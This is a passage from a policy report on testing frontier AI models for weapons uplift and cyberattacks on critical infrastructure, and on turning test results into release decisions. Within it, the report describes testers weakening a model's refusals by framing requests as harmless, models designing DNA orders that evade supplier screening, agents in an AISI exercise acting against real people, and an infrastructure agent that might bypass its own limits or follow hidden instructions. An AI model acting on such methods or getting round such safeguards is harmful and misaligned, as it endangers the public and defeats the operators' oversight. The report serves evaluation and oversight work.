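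Britain hopes to bring these systems closer together when it leads the G20 in 2027. The group includes the United States, China and the EU. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would seek agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter.

### How the three systems compare

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Developers that agree to | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of public services that could influence opinion |
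| What they submit | Access to the model | Notice; under the code, a safety framework and model report | Security assessment and filing documents |
| To whom | AISI | AI Office | Provincial and national CAC |
| When | By agreement | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; report normally by release day | Before public launch, with no fixed review period |
| Power to stop release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but approval is not required | Yes, in practice |

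Each set of rules would apply differently to the four systems in the earlier example. The EU's lower threshold would cover the distilled model but probably not the small biology model, which may not count as general-purpose anyway. China's filing rules probably wouldn't cover the biology model either, since a tool for redesigning viruses has little to do with public opinion. AISI could examine it only if the start-up agreed.

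## Testing whether a system helps people build weapons of mass destruction

To measure uplift, testers compare what people achieve with and without a model. They can do this with written questions or in a real laboratory. Written tests are cheaper and much more common.

Most public results come from developers and the groups that work with them. Under CAISI's agreements, an interagency group called TRAINS tests models for biological and chemical risks, and developers supply versions with few or no safeguards. As of May 2026, the group had not disclosed which tests it would use, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

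Developers report their own tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two danger levels, and Anthropic's levels are similar. At the lower level, a model could give real help to people with basic training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. At the higher level, it could help experts develop a new one. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023, so a model isn't judged harmless just because rival models already give the same help.

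### Expert question sets

The nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. It has 322 questions, many about why an experiment went wrong. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. With six statements there are 64 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent.

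Models now do far better. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, more than any of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for a later OpenAI model. In September OpenAI reported 56 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

These scores show that the models know things virologists usually learn through lab work, but not that anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly relevant to weapons risk because it covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, but it is still a written test. A low score on either test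 would be more informative to a reviewer than a high one, since a model that can't explain why an experiment failed probably can't help a novice fix it.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI tests models on 60 questions about know-how that people normally pick up only by doing the work, and it treats the experts' consensus score of 80 percent as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 percent, and refused or held back on another 16. To be cautious, OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, which gives 90 percent. SecureBio usually leaves refusals out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Either adjustment moves the model from below the warning level to above it. OpenAI suspects that the questions have become too easy to tell new models apart, and may retire them.

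Outsiders often can't see how developers make such choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from spring 2025 against a list of what developers should disclose. Even counting partial disclosure, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

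### Probing by specialists

A specialist can follow up on a model's answers, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. The model usually gave general advice and withheld practical details, though the scientists could sometimes weaken its refusals by making a request sound harmless. They thought this caution would probably limit how much the model could help novices. Experienced attackers might still benefit, for example by learning where their research was likely to get stuck.

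Anthropic asks its experts to rate how much uplift a model gives an attacker. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, more than a dozen experts explored how an attacker might use the model, then rated it from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3 and nobody gave it 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of the lower danger level. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would suggest the higher level.

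Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Experts may also misjudge how much a model would help other people. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most on subjects the user knew least about, but one warned that people may fail to notice its mistakes outside their own field.

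### Planning tasks scored by experts

In a planning task, participants write down how they would do something and experts grade the plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial comparing people with and without a model by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

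Anthropic's 2026 trial with Mythos Preview used a stricter marking scheme. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and even the best plan had two critical failures.

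Every plan would have failed as written. But people in a real laboratory can find a mistake and try again, so counting failures on paper may understate what a persistent group could do. The count may also overstate the group's abilities because, as Anthropic points out, even a perfect procedure would be hard to carry out.

In another trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. This is weak reassurance because the group was so small. If each person had a 25 percent chance of producing such a plan, all ten would still fail about 6 percent of the time.

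Testers can also use a defensive task. In a test of Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, though the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that a model can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, at least in written planning.

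### Controlled trials with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial in which 57 novices attempted biology tasks on computers. Some could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

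Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The success rate was about three and a half times as high with the models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, above the experts' average, while those without scored 5.1 percent.

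On one long virology task, the two groups did about equally well, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' help on that kind of task may lie in finding the right source. The models also often did better alone than when novices used them. The study's main weakness is that the results on the written question sets come from many answers by only ten people, all without a science background. Participants also knew which group they were in.

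In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters off. For eight weeks from June 2025, participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help, and graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

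Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

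The partial results favour the models a little. Among people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the main results proved sparse, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

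Participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for a harder task they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants using models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

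### How one trial can pass and fail

Suppose testers give 100 novices access to an AI model and the internet, and give another 100 access to only the internet. Nineteen people in the first group complete a laboratory task, compared with 10 in the second. The difference is 9 percentage points and the ratio is 1.9.

Chance could explain some of that gap. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from trial to trial, is √(0.19 × 0.81/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 4.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −0.7 to 18.7 points. A similar calculation on the logarithm of the ratio gives an interval for the ratio of 0.93 to 3.9.

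Whether the model passes depends on the rule that officials chose.

| Rule | Result of the trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the model only if the whole interval for the difference is above zero | −0.7 to 18.7 points | Pass |
| Fail the model if the estimated ratio is 2 or more | 1.9 | Pass |
| Pass the model only if the interval rules out a rise of 10 points | Upper end of 18.7 points | Fail |

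The first rule requires the reviewer to prove that the model helps, while the last requires the developer to prove that it doesn't help much. The first rule also gives developers an incentive to run small trials. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 4.2 and 13.8 points, and the model would fail.

In the laboratory trial, for example, the difference between the groups in growing cells has a P value of 0.059 when all 153 participants are counted. This is the probability of a gap at least that large in the models' favour if the models made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, it is 0.025. Under a rule with that threshold, the trial would therefore show an effect only if the people who dropped out were excluded. Counting everyone is safer, since the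 people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

### What newer system cards report

Both trials used models from 2025, so the main ones were roughly a year and a half old by December 2026. Participants in the laboratory trial also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in its last few weeks.

Newer system cards describe stronger models, but their findings rest mostly on written tests and expert opinion. In June 2026 Anthropic found it much harder than before to judge whether its new model, Mythos 5, was below the higher danger level. It concluded that Mythos 5 was below that level but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic was more confident that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher level, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would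 catch. It treats both models as having reached the lower level, though it says it can't be fully confident that they have.

OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached its lower level, as a precaution. The model exceeded the warning score on three of four tests after correction for refusals, though OpenAI says further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. To test for the higher level, OpenAI now asks models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four of these tests. OpenAI based most of the pass marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary.

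Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how one company responds to such uncertainty. The two products are the same model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for Mythos.

### Biological weapons

Pathogens reproduce, so an attacker might need only a little starting material. Practical skill is therefore a larger part of the barrier, which is why so many tests are about troubleshooting. Obtaining the material can still be difficult because many DNA suppliers screen orders.

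Some tests therefore measure whether a model can design orders that would get past the screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. On a similar test, one of GPT-6 Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the plan was practical.

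### Chemical weapons

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker has to make all of the agent needed for an attack, and handling it can kill the people making it. Governments also control trade in many of the ingredients. A useful test would have to measure whether a model helps someone overcome these obstacles, and few published tests do.

Anthropic relied on two chemical weapons experts to assess Mythos Preview and on three, who disagreed, to assess Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological attacks could be worse, and it also uses the results to judge chemical risks. That saves effort, but a model that is good at helping people keep cells alive isn't necessarily good at helping them make chemicals. CAISI's list of risks to test includes chemical weapons, but a reviewer there would find little reliable evidence about them in the companies' system cards.

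### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A company can't fully test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons by itself, because telling a real design principle from a plausible mistake requires comparing the model's output with classified facts, which only people with security clearances may see. The questions are sensitive too, since they could show which gaps in public knowledge matter most. Even a score can reveal classified information, because marking an answer correct confirms it.

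The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can do this work. In April 2024, Anthropic partnered with the agency to assess whether Claude could contribute to nuclear proliferation. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes a senior NNSA official who described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for such evaluations. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the agency tested successive versions of Claude on a Top Secret cloud system.

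The partners then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, such as a student's engineering homework. The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so, Anthropic explains, they used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the filter classified 96 percent of conversations correctly in early testing and that Anthropic was using it on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025. The 96 percent figure measures the filter's accuracy, not how much the model knows.

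Relying on one agency exposes this testing to politics. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that by early March 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, which could have affected the NNSA partnership.

Knowledge matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial plants, so a terrorist with a perfect design still couldn't build one without the material. WIRED quotes a sceptic who notes that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot. The more realistic concern is that a state with an existing programme could use a model to save time. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, take less expertise, so guarding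 the material probably does more good than restricting a model's advice.

### Is information the main barrier?

Sceptics argue that attackers fail for lack of skill, materials and organisation more often than for lack of information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempted biological attacks failed. Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have. The laboratory trial also supports the sceptics, because models that did very well on written tests made little measurable difference to how novices performed in the laboratory.

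Besides supplying information, models can now look at a photograph of a failed experiment, suggest what went wrong and plan the next attempt. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. Over several rounds, scientists carried out the model's suggestions and reported the results to it, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Robots can also do some of the manual work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting the model to an automated laboratory, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent.

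Those experiments show that models can troubleshoot, but the physical work was done by trained scientists or a well-equipped company, and a novice has neither the training nor the equipment. Novices would also struggle to catch a model's errors, and Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and invented figures until someone challenged it. The evidence so far therefore favours the sceptics when an untrained person works alone, but it comes from 2025 models and a trial too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

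The case for concern is stronger for people who already have some training, because they can do the laboratory work, know what to ask, and are more likely to notice a bad answer. Anthropic's experts called Mythos Preview a "force multiplier", and SecureBio worried more about experienced attackers than novices. Trials of novices can't measure how much AI helps trained people. Hong and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A government worried about a small group of trained biologists would need a different trial, with current models and participants who already have laboratory experience.

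## Testing whether a system could attack or operate critical infrastructure

A reviewer has to find out both whether someone could use a model to break into a power or water system and whether an operator could safely let the model run one. Proposals for AI review often treat these as a single thing to measure. But while a model that is very good at hacking may be harmless if a utility uses it to sort maintenance records, even a model that can't hack could poison a town if it controlled the chlorine dose and misread a sensor.

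### Tests of single skills

The simplest tests of how well a model can attack computer systems are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model succeeds if it exploits the weakness and retrieves the text. AISI, the British institute, has 95 of these exercises at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time at expert level and 99 percent at the level below.

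AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the faster rate by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend.

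These tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can still calculate a length only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed too often. A reviewer who relied on this suite alone could not tell whether a new model was slightly or far better than the last one.

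Other exercises measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100 percent on the company's individual exercises of this kind, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. A model with these abilities would be a greater threat to a small utility with nobody watching its network than to a large power company with a security team on duty all night. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

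Hardened targets matter because OpenAI uses them to define "Critical", its highest danger level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Exercises that test single skills can't establish either ability.

### Simulated networks

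To test a whole attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must complete many steps in order. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

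Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial controls. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April, but AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A reviewer who tested only the earlier version would have approved a less capable model than the later version with the same name.

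Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent. The odds would be worse for the attacker on a defended network, because a failed attempt might alert someone.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Despite its name, it simulates a commercial research company and doesn't test industrial controls. It has stronger protections than the older ranges and, unlike them, no weak path deliberately left for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took control of the target systems in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours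 and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Not solved | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | Failed every attempt |
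| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the newer model's price, a criminal group could make a hundred attempts for less than $17,000.

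AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical level. Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets seems to be evidence against this for GPT-6 Astra, but the two testers may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Zorz also notes that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended.

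The simulation also omits the forgotten accounts and old equipment that build up in a real company, which could make it harder than real life. AISI expected that better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could also improve the results. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out, AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so they show what might happen if someone stole a model or got around its safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could do.

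AISI could test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, only because it had already built the range. Building the range took five months, longer than any of the American review periods described earlier, so reviewers need to build their tests before the models arrive.

### Tests with industrial equipment

An attacker who controls an office network still has to reach the machinery and make it do something harmful. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether AI models could do this, using industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

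The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack, in 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 18 to 32 percent of the time. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36 percent, which weakens the case for exempting such models, as an American framework reportedly does. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so a reviewer can't use the results to decide about a particular one.

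These companies sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming results. AISI has no such reason, but only one of its ranges has industrial controls, and it has not published results from that range for the newest OpenAI models. The evidence that the best models can break into ordinary company networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can damage a working power station.

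A model can also help a human attacker without completing an attack itself. AISI did not measure this kind of uplift on Zero Energy. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against the kind of controllers that water utilities use. A count of completed attacks can also understate the danger because, as Sabin points out, even a failed attack might interrupt a service if industrial equipment reacts badly to unexpected commands.

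Whether an attack would succeed also depends on the target. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Officials cannot learn how many such weaknesses a particular utility has by testing a model.

The tests can cause harm too. In July, AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. A pause that long would last about twice as long as the American order's entire review window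 for a model.

### Letting a model run equipment

The most detailed official advice on running infrastructure with AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies from six other countries. Following it is voluntary. The guidance describes simple predictive models as the usual kind of AI close to the machinery, where they might warn that a generator is wearing out. Language models are usually used in the business offices. The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

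A model that scores well in a laboratory may still be unsafe at a plant, because the harm from a mistake depends on how the plant uses the model. An engineer can reject a change that the model only recommends, but if the model controls a pump's speed directly, a mistake may do damage before anyone notices. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

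Human involvement can become a formality. Operators who rely on AI for months may lose the skill to run the plant without it, and they may start ignoring real alarms after frequent false ones. The guidance recommends training people to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. It also recommends testing in stages, first on purpose-built test equipment, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then in the working plant. A model that passes can still become less accurate if the plant changes, so the operator has to keep checking it.

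The Department of Homeland Security took a broader approach in its November 2024 framework, which assigns roles to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). That division makes sense because developers and operators have different expertise, in the models and the physical equipment respectively. But the framework is voluntary, as Morrison Foerster notes, so no one has to prove that the model and the infrastructure are safe together. The framework also built partly on Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, according to Alston & Bird.

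### An agent that switches power lines

Suppose a utility lets an AI agent open and close circuit breakers to keep electricity flowing after a fault. Two lines supply a town, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. The town is using 130 megawatts, so each line carries 65. A sensor wrongly reports a fault on one line, and the agent disconnects it. The other line must then carry all 130 megawatts. Its automatic protection shuts it down to prevent damage, and the town loses power.

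The agent responded correctly to the information it had, so it might have earned a perfect score on a test of the model alone. On a mild day, when the town used only 80 megawatts, the same command would not have caused a blackout. A reviewer can find this danger only by testing the agent together with the grid.

A simple separate program could prevent the blackout by calculating the load on each line and blocking any command that would push a line over its limit. Suppose the agent gives 50 commands a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. Without the program, it would give a dangerous command every 20 days on average. If the program blocked 99 percent of them, one would get through about every five and a half years. This estimate holds only if the program and the agent fail for different reasons. If both relied on the same broken sensor, the program might let the dangerous command through.

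Unlike an outside attacker, the agent is already inside the utility's network. If it is good at hacking and pursues its task too aggressively, it might get around limits that would stop a weaker model. The utility should therefore use equipment that the agent can't reach to enforce those limits and the locks that stop anyone from switching on a line while a crew is repairing it.

A reviewer could use a list like this one.

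| What to check | What would fail the installation |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can operate equipment outside its task or change its own limits |
| Separate protection | A dangerous command gets through, or the protection depends on the same sensor as the agent |
| Human override | Operators can't disconnect the agent at once, or they approve deliberately wrong recommendations in a drill |
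| Fallback | The grid doesn't return safely to ordinary controls when the agent stops |
| Resistance to manipulation | Instructions hidden in a message or data file change the agent's commands |
| Records | Investigators can't tell the agent's commands from a person's |
| Updates | The supplier can change the model without new tests |

In the United States, the regulator would depend on whether the lines were high-voltage or local. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Breaking one can cost a utility more than $1 million a day. State utility commissions generally oversee local lines. These bodies could act if the agent caused a utility to break an existing rule, even if the rule didn't mention AI. CAISI could test the underlying model but couldn't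 order the utility to disconnect it.

### A central agency or the sector's regulator

Supporters of central review can point out that many sectors may use the same model. If a hidden instruction can mislead it at a power company, a similar one may work at a hospital. Regulators would waste effort if each had to discover this separately, and few could hire enough people who understand both AI and hacking. The NSA also knows about foreign attackers' methods that a water regulator may never hear of.

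A central agency would struggle to review each use, though. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, with different pumps, staff and backup arrangements. CISA and its partners acknowledge that each sector has its own safety procedures and note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. A sector's regulator already knows its plants and can inspect them again after an operator changes the agent's permissions, long after a review before the model's release would have ended.

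Some sector regulators have weak powers. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. Making such a regulator responsible for AI would achieve little unless Congress also gave it clear authority and money for inspectors.

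It would probably work better for a central agency to test the model once and for each sector's regulator to decide what operators may let it do. The regulators would need to know how easily outsiders can manipulate the model and whether it tends to exceed its instructions. They might not learn this under the current American system, because the NSA's hacking benchmark is classified and the June order does not require officials to share results with them.

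Few proposals cover AI systems that operate critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 selects models for their hacking ability, and none of the five American bills compared earlier would require a utility to prove that a particular installation is safe. Warner's test-bed is for testing attacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still write rules for its own utilities. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 already requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, but the operator can write that policy after the system is in use.

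The European Union's postponed high-risk rules come closest to requiring a review of AI systems before they are used to operate critical infrastructure, and Britain's proposed cyber amendment might cover some cases. As of December 2026, the United States has plenty of official advice for a utility that wants to connect an AI agent to its circuit breakers, but no general requirement that anyone review the agent first.

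## Turning test results into a release decision

Two officials can look at the same test results and reach opposite decisions about whether a developer may release a model if they disagree about how much danger is acceptable or what to compare the danger with. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in oversight.

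### Four criteria and one invented model

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at biology. In a large trial, people with some laboratory training attempt a difficult step in growing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Ten percent succeed using only the internet, 27 percent using the best open-weight model (which anyone can already download), and 30 percent using the new model without safeguards.

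The company plans to keep the model on its own servers. With the safeguards on, testers posing as attackers get a useful answer in 2 percent of attempts, and the company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts. Economists expect the model to bring $2 billion a year in benefits, mostly through faster vaccine research.

An official sets a fixed capability limit before seeing the model. If the limit is a 25 percent success rate with safeguards off, the company can't release the invented model. Developers know what would block a release, and the limit doesn't loosen because a rival was careless. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits, which would be one such limit. But refusing the invented model would do little to stop an attacker, who could download the open model and do nearly as well.

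If officials judge each new model only by the risk it adds, small increases can add up to a large one. Under a rule that allows an increase of 5 percentage points over the best tool already available, they would approve the new model, which raises the success rate by 3 points. But if each new model adds 4 points to the one before, ten releases take the success rate from 10 percent to 50 percent, and officials approve every one.

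They could avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does when it compares its models with the tools of 2023. The hypothetical model adds 20 points compared with the internet alone, so it fails. But a fixed baseline turns the rule back into a fixed limit, in this case 15 percent.

Another official might care only about the risk that remains after safeguards, since customers will never use the model without them. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with a 2 percent chance of getting a useful answer, has a 33 percent chance of getting at least one. If the limit is 10 percent per account, the model fails. If the company closed accounts after three attempts, the chance would fall to about 6 percent and the model would pass. These figures treat the attempts as independent, but a real attacker would probably learn from each failure. The figures also wouldn't apply if someone stole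 the weights.

Weighing benefit against harm, as auditors would under the FRONTIER Act, is the only one of the four approaches that counts benefits such as vaccines. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and officials think that releasing the model raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year, far less than the benefits. If the increase were 1 in 400, the expected harm would be $2.5 billion a year, more than the benefits, and the model would fail. Laboratory trials can't show which probability is right, because that depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what other obstacles they face. The calculation also ignores who benefits and who is harmed.

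| Criterion | Limit | Result | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | 25% success without safeguards | 30% | Refuse | A limit above 30% |
| Added risk | 5 points above the best available tool | 3 points | Approve | Comparing with the internet alone |
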